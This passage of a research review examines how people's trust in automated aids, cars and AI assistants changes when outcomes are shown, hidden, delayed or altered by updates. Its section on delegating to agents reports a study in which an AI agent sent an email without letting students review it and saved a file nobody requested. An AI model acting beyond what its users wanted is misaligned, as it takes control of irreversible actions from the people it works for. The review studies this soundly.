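Students relied far more on the assistant that had been right when they were shown the results, but its record made no significant difference when the results were hidden. This is the strongest evidence for the premise that Lu and Yin's experiment undermines, and the apparent conflict is explained by the experiments' designs. Here, every assistant agreed with the student on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, and students were confident about all four. Students therefore could not use agreement as a substitute for results to tell a helpful assistant from an unhelpful one,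 and most of the learning disappeared when results were hidden.

Some learning may still have occurred. In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students later rated how often their assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.0 for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for the unhelpful one. On the first question, before the assistant had any record, students who disagreed with it accepted its answer 88 per cent of the time when it was arguing for the truth and 54 per cent when it was not. Yet on the fifth question, which they felt unsure about, they accepted the helpful assistant's answer 90 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one's 89 per cent. They seem to have judged some of the arguments without drawing conclusions about the assistant making them.

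These experiments withheld results from the first conversation onwards, so the lack of feedback preserved the high trust students arrived with rather than a belief based on earlier results.

### Forgetting and silence

A belief can also change when no outcomes are reported. The simplest possibility is that people drift back towards what they expected before they had any experience. Suppose a driver has learned that one program is right 90 per cent of the time but expects programs in general to be right about 70 per cent of the time. If the gap shrinks by 2 per cent with each forecast whose outcome is withheld, the driver's estimate falls to about 77 per cent after 50 forecasts.

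Forgetting can raise trust instead of lowering it. In the theory of memory that Blaha and colleagues used, a memory's strength is inversely proportional to the square root of its age. Suppose a driver sees nine right forecasts followed by a wrong one, and estimates the forecasts' accuracy by weighting each remembered result by its strength. The wrong forecast is the most recent, so it counts for a fifth of the total and the estimate is 0.80. After 90 more forecasts whose results the driver doesn't see, all ten memories are old and nearly equal in strength. The wrong forecast then counts for a tenth, and the estimate rises to 0.90. Under the delta rule, the estimate would stay the same over those 90 forecasts.

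It is unknown how quickly beliefs about automation fade. Research on word learning suggests that removing feedback can itself have an effect. *Entering into a self-regulated learning mode prevents detrimental effects of feedback removal on memory* compared people who worked out the meanings of new words first with feedback and then without it to people who did the reverse, and tested their memory the next day. Its main conclusion is that removing feedback can harm memory, but people can avoid the harm by regulating their own learning. If the same holds for automation, a person who has relied on results during training may pay less attention once they stop. That would affect what they notice while results are hidden more than what they already believe.

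People may also read silence as good news. Often they are right to. If customers complain about 60 per cent of late deliveries, and the dispatcher expects the program to be right 80 per cent of the time, a day without a complaint raises the chance that the forecast was right to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 91 per cent

If complaints go to another office, a dispatcher learns nothing from not receiving any. A dispatcher who counts each quiet day as a success, with a learning rate of 0.03, will raise their expectation of success from 80 to 96 per cent in 50 days without seeing any results. In an experiment, the risk of this mistake is greatest when the first phase marked only the errors, for example with a buzzer, because participants may then take the silence in the hidden phase for a run of successes. Researchers can prevent the confusion by telling participants that results are no longer being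 shown.

### Trust over 300 trials

A group of experiments at Dalhousie University in Canada found nearly the reverse of what would be expected if hiding results preserved trust and showing them corrected it. In that case, trust ratings would stay flat without feedback and follow a system's reliability with it.

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify the dominant colour in images with the help of an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another. Participants received no feedback on whether they or the aid had been right. In the group with declining reliability, trust started high and fell as the aid got worse, which is the sensible response. Trust also fell in the group whose aid was improving, and according to the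 Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the study took place, it was still falling when the aid had become perfect.

The lab suggests that people given a poor aid stopped considering its recommendations, and without feedback had no way to find out that it had improved. That would explain why trust didn't recover, but not why it kept falling. Boredom from judging 300 nearly balanced images might explain the fall, but trust rose in a further experiment where reliability went from 70 to 100 per cent.

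Agreement doesn't explain the difference either. Suppose people judge the images correctly 70 per cent of the time on their own. By the formula above, an aid whose accuracy improves from 50 to 100 per cent would agree with them on 50 per cent of trials at first and 70 per cent at the end. For an aid that improves from 70 to 100 per cent, agreement would rise only from 58 to 70 per cent. People who judged the aid by agreement should have gained more trust in the first case, yet trust fell in that case and rose in the second. A lasting first impression explains these results better. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions* likewise concludes that some early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely too much or too little on a system after its performance changes.

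Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then gave 80 people a similar task and showed them the correct answer after every trial. In the group whose aid improved, a delta-rule learner's estimate would have risen from 50 to 97 per cent at a learning rate of 0.03, which is typical of the slow rates that fitted people's judgements in the vessel experiments. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group, and were higher throughout among people whose aid had started at 100 per cent.

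| Experiment | Results shown? | Reliability of the aid | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | 50% to 100% | Fell |
| | No | 100% to 50% | Started high, then fell |
| | No | 70% to 100% | Rose |
| Holland and colleagues | No | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | No significant change |

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust. The fourth row of the table makes this doubtful, because trust was just as stable in an experiment without feedback, although people in that experiment gave their own answer before they saw the aid's, which may have made a difference. The researchers ran these experiments at different times, changed more than the feedback between them, and did not randomly assign who saw results, so the comparison can count against a simple rule but can't show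 what effect feedback has.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 2025 result. The statistical test comparing the groups seems to treat repeated ratings from the same person as largely separate observations, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. Participants may also have noticed the aid improving but left their trust ratings unchanged.

The participants' performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but this doesn't show that they learned, because it would have happened even if nobody's reliance had changed. For example, a person who is right 70 per cent of the time alone and follows the aid on a random 60 per cent of trials will be right on 58 per cent of trials when the aid is 50 per cent reliable and 88 per cent when it is perfect.

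Jones and colleagues' randomized comparison shows that seeing results can quickly change how much people rely on a system that is always right or always wrong. But the correction was incomplete. In their first experiment, after feedback showed students that the unhelpful assistant had been wrong four times in a row, they still accepted its answer 61 per cent of the time on a question they were unsure about.

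### Delayed, selective and partial results

Outside the laboratory, results seldom vanish completely. They arrive late, or for some decisions and not others, or as a single total.

Delay makes it harder to connect a result with its cause. Jones and colleagues give the examples of financial, dietary and career advice, whose consequences may take months to appear and depend on many other things. Delay can also change which belief a result affects. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, people chose between paintings and learned what the chosen ones had earned at auction only after making all their decisions. The researchers assumed that immediate feedback could affect people's opinion of both paintings, since people would still be thinking of both. Similarly, a driver who gets stuck on the pass this morning may immediately think better of the valley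 road, but a report of the delay that arrives a month later may lower only the driver's opinion of the pass.

Selective feedback is more dangerous because it can look complete. Lu and Yin mention college admissions, where nobody finds out how a rejected student would have done. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 applicants and the college admits exactly those. If 54 of them do well, the model appears to be right 90 per cent of the time. If 20 of the 40 rejected applicants would also have done well, the model was right to reject only the other 20, so it was right about 74 of the 100 applicants.

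When people see results only if they rely on a system, too little trust is harder to correct than too much. Suppose a driver follows the program only when they think it is at least 70 per cent reliable, and learns the result only then. The driver starts with an estimate of 80 per cent and a learning rate of 0.2. One wrong forecast lowers the estimate to 64 per cent, so the driver stops following the program and sees no more results. The estimate stays at 64 per cent even if the program is right 95 per cent of the time. A driver who trusts a bad program too much keeps following it and so sees it fail. The lab gave a similar explanation for why trust in the improving aid never recovered.

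The total number of correct results gives people less information than separate results, but may be enough to correct an overall impression. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people did the speed-dating task and learned between the two phases that the model had been right in either 50 or 80 per cent of the first 20 cases. Their later reliance depended on this figure, and the level of agreement no longer had a significant effect of its own. If a program's reliability doesn't change, a dispatcher who hears each month that 16 of 20 forecasts were right can estimate it as well as someone who saw every result, but can't tell from the total whether all four mistakes came during storms.

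Users can also estimate their own accuracy from a total. Someone who agreed with a model on half the cases and then learns that it was right on 80 per cent of all cases can use the formula above to work out that their own accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. With 80 per cent agreement, they would conclude that they had been right every time. Lu and Yin offer a similar explanation for a surprising hint in their data that, among people whose model had been right 80 per cent of the time, those who had disagreed with it more relied on it slightly more afterwards. The difference was not significant.

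### Preserving a belief and preserving an accurate one

An unchanged belief about a system stays accurate only if the system performs as it did when people learned about it. Suppose a driver learns over the summer that the program is right 90 per cent of the time, then stops receiving results. If the program's accuracy falls to 60 per cent in winter and the driver's estimate stays the same, the estimate is 30 points too high. A driver who is right 75 per cent of the time alone would then make 24 correct judgements on average over 40 winter days by following the program, instead of 30 by judging alone.

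Seeing results can also make an accurate belief less accurate. If the program stays 80 per cent reliable and the driver knows it, the driver should keep following it. But with a learning rate of 0.2, a single wrong forecast lowers the driver's estimate to 64 per cent, below their opinion of their own judgement, and it takes two right forecasts in a row to bring the estimate back above 75 per cent. A driver who saw no results would have kept following the program. Withholding results helps a person who already knows how reliable a stable system is, tends to overreact, and has no other reason to change their mind. It harms a person who started with a false belief or whose system has changed.

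A short phase without outcome feedback is usually worthwhile for the researcher. Forty answers without feedback measure a belief more precisely than one answer could, and participants lose little if they leave with a slightly outdated opinion of an imaginary aid. When users of a real system get no feedback, the harm grows with every change to the system. They may never notice that their belief is wrong, because they don't see the outcomes that would correct it.

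### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments trains people with results, then randomly assigns them to keep seeing results or stop, and measures how their beliefs change. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, but the groups without feedback never had results to learn from. Lu and Yin's experiment had two phases but never showed participants the result of any individual case.

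The missing experiment would first give all participants the same training, say 60 mornings with a navigation program that forecasts whether a mountain pass will be open and is right 80 per cent of the time. Each morning, participants would see the forecast, the roads available, the program's recommendation and the result. After training, they would estimate the chance that the program's next forecast will be right. They would also predict which road it would recommend at various stated chances that the pass is open, and these predictions would measure the risk attitude they attribute to it.

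For the next 60 mornings, a third of participants would continue to see every result, a third would see none, and a third would see one in five, chosen at random. The choice has to be random because if people saw results only when they took the program's advice, their reliance on it would determine which results they saw. Within each group, the program would stay 80 per cent reliable for half the participants and fall to 60 per cent for the rest, so that the experiment could distinguish an accurate belief from one that simply hasn't changed.

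The explanations in this section predict different final estimates. The table assumes that everyone finishes training with an estimate of 80 per cent, that learning rates are 0.03, and that estimates drift 2 per cent a morning towards an expectation of 70 per cent. It also assumes that people who judge the program by whether it agrees with them make their own forecast first, are right 75 per cent of the time and count every disagreement as the program's mistake.

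| What people do | Estimate if reliability stays at 80% | Estimate if it falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from results, which they see | 80% | 63% |
| Learn only from results, which are hidden | 80% | 80% |
| Drift towards their earlier expectation | 73% | 73% |
| Count silence as success | 97% | 97% |
| Judge by agreement with their own forecasts | 67% | 59% |

People who judged by agreement would come close to the truth after the drop, but only by luck, since they would also underrate a program that had not changed. In a study that included only the declining program, this could easily look like successful learning.

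A finding of "no significant change" in the group that doesn't see outcomes would not show that the belief survived, because a real change could go undetected in a small or noisy study. The researchers should decide beforehand how much the average can change and still count as stable. If they allow five percentage points either way, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, they need about 80 people in each condition to have a good chance of confirming stability when the average has not changed.

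The two beliefs may well change separately, because people in the hidden group would still see which roads the program recommends. Their predictions of its choices could keep improving while their estimate of its accuracy stayed the same. To test whether a belief about risk attitude lasts without evidence, the researchers would need another group from whom they hid the recommendations too. Pan and colleagues did this in their prediction trials, but only for a few trials, and the new group would need to go without recommendations for an hour or a week.

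## Evidence from driving, workplaces and AI assistants

Most of the experiments described so far were short, and the researchers made the system fail often enough to study people's reactions. Outside the laboratory, a user may see hundreds of successes for every failure and usually has more to lose, and a software update may change the system. Researchers also have less control over what each user sees.

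### Takeovers and malfunctions in a simulated car

A driving simulator feels only somewhat like driving, but it lets researchers decide when the automation fails. Kraus and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments in a mock-up car that steered, braked and overtook on a simulated motorway. In the first, 31 participants played Tetris while the car drove itself. The car prompted everyone to take over, and for about half of them it also malfunctioned once, slowing down and stopping at the roadside. Participants repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7, using a short version of Jian and colleagues' questionnaire.

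Average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 in the group that had no malfunction. In the other group, it fell from 5.7 to 5.1 after the malfunction and returned to 5.7 after one more overtaking manoeuvre. The first takeover request also caused only a brief dip. But trust fell after a second request near the end and had not recovered by the last rating, so repeated interruptions may reduce trust for longer.

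Trust recovered from the malfunction faster than a simple delta rule would predict. If a malfunction counts as 1 on the trust scale and a smooth manoeuvre as 7, a learning rate of 0.13 explains the fall, but one smooth manoeuvre would then raise trust only to about 5.3. Participants may have dismissed the malfunction as a one-off, or decided that a car that stops safely can be trusted to handle its own faults. The questionnaire given just after the malfunction was also longer, which may explain a little of the dip, since the other group's trust fell slightly at the same point.

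In the second experiment, with 47 people, Kraus and colleagues told some participants beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. These participants also experienced a malfunction during practice. The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start. When the car later malfunctioned, trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67 among informed participants and from 5.60 to 5.13 among uninformed ones.

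Kraus and colleagues conclude that prior information can prevent the loss of trust, but their evidence does not fully support this. Trust dipped significantly in one group and not in the other. They did not directly test the difference between the groups, which had only 11 and 12 people. They also gave the explanation and the practice malfunction together. The explanation may have mattered more than the malfunction, since everyone in the first experiment had experienced an unexplained malfunction in practice and trust still fell.

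The simulator let Kraus and colleagues give every participant the same fault at the same moment, which would be hard to do safely in traffic. But nobody could get hurt, and because the experiments measured trust only by ratings, they can't show whether people who regained their trust also stopped watching the road.

### Months with few failures

Suppose a driving aid fails on one trip in 1,000. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure in the first year. After a year without failures, a commuter who started from a uniform prior would estimate the aid's reliability at 99.8 per cent, close to the true average of 99.9 per cent. But suppose all the failures involve stopped vehicles, which the commuter meets on one trip in 500 and the aid misses half the time. When a stopped vehicle appears, the aid is only 50 per cent reliable, so the commuter's estimate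 is nearly 50 points too high.

A driver who has read the manual may know about such a limit without having experienced it. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, tested how long this knowledge lasts. ACC (adaptive cruise control) keeps a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead. Fifteen drivers new to ACC read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

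These drivers lost a correct belief about the system's limits without seeing any result that contradicted it. This counts against the idea that people keep a belief when they see no outcomes that bear on it. However, the drivers were still seeing the system succeed at everything else. They may have forgotten the limits, or generalized from the successes and concluded that the manual was too cautious.

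In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, 37 owners took the same test six times. The test covered what the system does and where it fails, for example whether it reliably detects motorcycles. Owners also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

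The average knowledge score rose from 68.6 to 74.9 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Confidence rose from 70.6 to 84.1 per cent of the maximum, which was clearly significant. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an owner with no confidence would still score 25 per cent on the confidence measure, but the evidence for a rise in confidence is stronger than for a rise in knowledge. Owners already knew most of what the system does (89.5 per cent correct at the start) but much less about its limits, where their score rose from 57.5 to 65.9 per cent.

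| Owners after six months | Number | Final score | Change in score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 points | +19.2 points |
| Knowledgeable but less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | +2.8 |
| Less knowledgeable but confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | +18.5 |
| Less knowledgeable and less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | +8.9 |

The 12 owners in the third row became much more confident without learning more. But Carney and colleagues formed these groups from the final results, so owners who did badly on the last test by chance were more likely to be put in a group whose score had fallen. The averages for all 37 owners don't have this problem.

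At the end, 27 of the owners drove a simulator in which, for example, the cruise control failed to detect a slow motorcycle. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. In an earlier study, the researchers had trained one group of drivers extensively and another very little. The owners knew more than the second group but less than the first, and they reacted to the motorcycle more slowly than the extensively trained group. They had apparently learned less about the system's limits in six months of ownership than they could have in a training session. The researchers could observe ordinary learning by following owners in their own cars, but they could not choose which failures each owner met. Taking the same test repeatedly may also have prompted owners to think about limits they would otherwise have ignored.

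Drivers who know about a system's limits may still fail to act on that knowledge in an emergency. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers took part in three experiments on a test track. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits. Drivers can apparently see a danger, have been told that the car might not react to it, and still expect the car to brake. The experiments used real cars, but each driver could be surprised only once, and some may have assumed that researchers would not let them come to harm.

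Experience can also change how closely people watch the road. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week field trial of Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, with 29 drivers. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more often with Pilot Assist than they had in the first two weeks, while the third did it often from the start.

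Drivers choose when to switch automation on, so comparing it with manual driving can be misleading. Around Salt Lake City, 30 commuters drove partly automated cars for six to eight weeks. They did more unrelated tasks, such as texting, with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand. But there was no significant difference between driving with the automation on and driving on randomly chosen days when researchers had told them to leave it off. Drivers may turn it on in easy conditions, when they would be more distracted anyway. Still, drivers who received warnings about inattention got them more often as the weeks went on.

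### When an update makes a sound belief wrong

A driver who has learned a system's limits can still misjudge it after its maker changes it. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) reports that in September 2023, after an update to its driving software, a Tesla swerved towards a median at high speed and the driver had to intervene.

An update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose fair and stormy days are equally common, and the van driver knows that the navigation program is right on 95 per cent of fair days and 65 per cent of stormy days. The driver is right 75 per cent of the time without it, and so follows the program on fair days and ignores it in storms. An update then makes the program much better in storms and somewhat worse on fair days.

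| Share of correct judgements | Fair days | Stormy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Driver using the old version | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| New version alone | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Driver using the new version with old habits | 85% | 75% | 80% |
| Driver using the new version with revised habits | 85% | 95% | 90% |

The program improves by ten points on average, but the driver's results get five points worse. Feedback would help only slowly. Over 20 fair mornings, the new version makes an average of three mistakes instead of one, but the driver still has an 18 per cent chance of seeing no more than one. If the driver has stopped looking at the forecast in storms, they won't notice that it has improved there until they start looking again.

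Bansal and co-authors found a similar pattern in 2019. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) reports that in their study, updates disrupted users' mental models and the accuracy of people working with AI dropped sharply. Accuracy eventually returned to its earlier level as users learned how the new version behaved. People who see no results might not recover this way.

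Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. For example, a doctor might enter identical symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, because training a system on more data can make it less accurate. The same confusion can arise between two copies of a system in use at the same time, if a doctor works at two hospitals that update their copies separately.

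One response is that the doctor doesn't need to understand the change and should follow whichever judgment is more reliable, their own or the system's. Hatherley replies that which is more reliable may depend on whether they are compared on the whole population or on patients with a particular disease. An improvement in average accuracy therefore doesn't settle what the doctor should do for an individual patient. The argument explains why updates could cause trouble, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

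### Changes that users fail to notice

Mohanty and colleagues tested whether people notice an unannounced update. They asked 252 people to search a collection of American Civil War portraits for other photographs of a given person. In each of eight trials, one of two facial recognition models, chosen at random, produced a ranked list of possible matches. One model dated from 2017 and the other from 2021. Participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous trial.

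The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, and the newer one ranked true matches much higher. Even so, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed only 48.9 per cent of the time. They reported a change in 57 per cent of cases where the model had changed and in 62 per cent of cases where it had not. These figures suggest that participants tended to report a change whether or not there had been one, although Mohanty and colleagues describe people as better at detecting a change than at recognising that the model was the same.

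Participants did respond to the quality of the results. Without knowing which model they were using, they rated the newer one's accuracy at 34 and the older one's at 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. They apparently attributed the difference to the photographs, which changed from trial to trial along with the model. People often face the same problem outside the laboratory, where a run of bad answers could mean that the system has changed or that the questions have become harder.

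The better model also helped less than its own performance would suggest. Participants found 63 per cent of the available true matches, up from 56 per cent, but the share of their chosen matches that were correct stayed at about 81 per cent.

The researchers then studied ten regular users of a website for identifying such portraits, who kept diaries for two weeks. These users knew there was a new model and could switch between it and the old one. They chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Knowing about the change didn't give them an accurate picture of it. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and another suspected that the new one was reading text in the images. The diaries recorded real users working on photographs they cared about. But each user chose which photographs to try, so their theories may have differed partly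 because they had seen different evidence.

### Judging a language model by its answers

An update to a chatbot may also change the style of its answers, which can affect trust separately from accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models, and that longer explanations made them more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question often never learns whether the answer was right, so they may judge it by its length and fluency instead. An update that only made answers longer could therefore make a chatbot seem more capable.

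Steyvers and colleagues knew the correct answer to every question, so they could measure the gap between belief and accuracy exactly. Real users ask about things they need to know, and can sometimes check the answer or notice that it doesn't work. The gap may therefore be a different size in everyday use.

### Delegating to AI agents

An AI agent can act as well as answer questions, so users need to predict what it will do without asking them first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5.

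| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email and most wanted it to ask before acting on that task. The researchers had classed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, but students rated it much like the low-stakes ones. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people's trust falls more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. But in the submission check, the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check. It never submitted the assignment, so the task was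 not a fair test of how people react when an agent takes a high-stakes action.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regretting that an agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although their instructions were to have it sent. One acknowledged asking for this but still expected a chance to review the email. The agent may have followed their request but done more than they wanted.

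Errors could also explain some of the regret. Students rated the email as the least successful task, and someone who disliked the wording would have had more reason to want a preview. The researchers had also asked for the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. The schedule task is a clearer example, because the schedule itself was useful, but eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they had not asked for. An experiment could separate the two causes by giving everyone an equally good email and randomizing whether the agent shows it before sending.

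People's stated preferences may differ from what they do. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded how 73 students managed posts and user accounts on a website. One group worked by hand, one could also ask an AI assistant to make changes, and one was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The researchers expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, such as deleting a record.

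| Type of operation | Average number of messages to the assistant per task |
|---|---|
| Read | 0.39 |
| Delete | 0.39 |
| Create | 0.35 |
| Update | 0.25 |

The differences were not significant (p = 0.086), and students used the assistant about as much for deleting records as for reading them. Dizon and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the number of messages is a crude measure of delegation. Three messages might mean that a student delegated three tasks, or that one task needed two corrections. A student might also delegate a deletion but word the request more carefully. Everyone did the 16 tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect of risk.

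About half the variation in the number of messages came from differences between people. Some students hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it. They may have trusted it less or preferred doing the work themselves, but the researchers did not ask about trust.

Both experiments used agents that carried out real operations, which is more realistic than asking people to imagine delegating a task. But the students worked with made-up documents or records, and the agent in the OpenClaw study sent email from a test account. Someone who lets an agent delete a fictional user may be more careful with a real customer's account. The sessions were also too short to show whether people would stop checking the agent after months without a serious mistake, as some drivers seem to do with their cars.

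## Tests of ways to improve reliance

The maker of a navigation program can try to improve how drivers rely on it by describing its limits in advance, showing the data behind a forecast, or warning drivers who seem to trust it too much. In many tests of such measures, researchers examine whether trust rises. A better test is whether people accept more of the system's right advice and reject more of its wrong advice, because a measure can easily improve one while worsening the other.

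*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares several ways of displaying advice from an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8 per cent of the right advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 per cent of the right advice but overrode only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. The share of appropriate decisions rose from about 62 to 67 per cent, but only because most of the advice was right. If the AI had been right half the time, the same rates of following and overriding would have produced about 56 per cent with either display.

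Two measures from signal detection theory help to separate better judgement from greater willingness to agree:

*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right advice accepted) + *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a *d′* of 0. A more negative *c* means the person is more willing to accept advice of either kind. *d′* was nearly the same for the two displays (0.3 and 0.4), while *c* went from −0.31 to −0.56.

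### Information and examples before use

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tested whether telling people about an AI's limits beforehand makes their trust more accurate. Each of the 418 UK participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each image came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar the image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result. Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy.

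Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five introductions. The first had no example assessments, the second had confident examples, the third had unconfident examples, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment.

Examples alone made little difference. Ventura and colleagues compared participants' ratings of trust and estimated accuracy with six measures of the AI's performance. Results for the introduction that disclosed limits differed significantly from those for the introduction without examples on three of the measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The introduction explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in calibration, while the set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 30 per cent. Ventura and colleagues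 conclude that experience with an AI matters more than advance information.

The second figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. If everyone rated the AI 70 regardless of what they saw, participants whose cases included 70 per cent correct assessments would seem perfectly calibrated, and those whose cases included 50 per cent would be 20 points off. The set of cases explained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves. Participants never saw the correct diagnoses, which may be why Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved with experience.

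The disclosure took participants little time, but the study measured ratings, not decisions, so it can't show whether the disclosure would have led anyone to reject a wrong assessment. More thorough instruction may have a larger effect, as Carney and colleagues' results with extensively trained drivers suggest.

### Showing how a system reached its advice

If a display shows a driver that a forecast left out last night's snowfall, the driver has a reason to reject that particular forecast. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this kind of display with 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In each of 200 missions, an automated aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Rain and other conditions could change these figures. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time,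 and students learned after each mission whether it had been.

For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to each factor. For the other half, it also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and its scores for both vehicles. If the aid had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's chart. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so students who rejected the advice whenever they found a mistake would sometimes have been wrong.

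| Students who received no confidence information | Less transparent display | More transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| *d′* | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

These figures imply that students chose the right vehicle in about 82 per cent of missions with the first display and 86 or 87 per cent with the second. With the second display, they were better at telling right advice from wrong, and did so faster and with slightly less effort. But the same students had been right 84 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without the aid, so the less transparent aid may have saved them time without making them more accurate.

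Students rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice because they also became readier to agree. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that this could lead to overreliance. Whether it was a mistake depends on the cost of each error. If both kinds are equally bad and the aid's reliability is *R*, the best value of *c* is

ln((1 − *R*) / *R*) / *d′*

When an aid is right 75 per cent of the time and *d′* is 2.18, the best value is −0.50, so the students' −0.40 was still slightly too sceptical. If accepting wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best value would be 0, and becoming more willing to agree would be a mistake.

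A second experiment with the same kind of task, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), also found that transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and co-authors in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another experiment, Gegoff and co-authors told people before each block of trials how reliable the aid was. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they expected a less reliable aid, but not when they expected a more reliable one. People who expect good advice may not examine the display closely enough to find the errors.

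Transparency may also fail when people lack the knowledge to check what they see. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer. When they also saw the AI's explanation, their accuracy was about the same (48.8 per cent), but their confidence rose. They could have reached about 76 per cent by always accepting the AI's answer. The students in the vehicle experiment could check the aid's chart against a map, but people who find questions this hard may be unable to tell a sound explanation from one that only seems plausible.

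### Explaining an unexpected change of plan

An explanation can also protect trust when a system does something its user did not expect. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (*The Journey or the Destination*, 2024) had 82 people follow a robot through a virtual military mission to collect supplies. In a training mission, the robot crossed a river by bridge, as planned. In the next mission, it left the planned route. Half the participants got no explanation, while the other half heard a voice explain that the river had dried up and there was now a faster route. The detour then either brought the team to its destination two minutes early or ended in quicksand, and the mission failed.

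Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Ratings fell after the silent turn but stayed stable after the explained one, a gap of 1.2 points. The explanation did not increase reported workload, and participants who heard it did just as well at a second task, counting barrels along the way. The explanation probably mattered more than the voice itself, because the voice's routine updates during the training mission had not raised trust.

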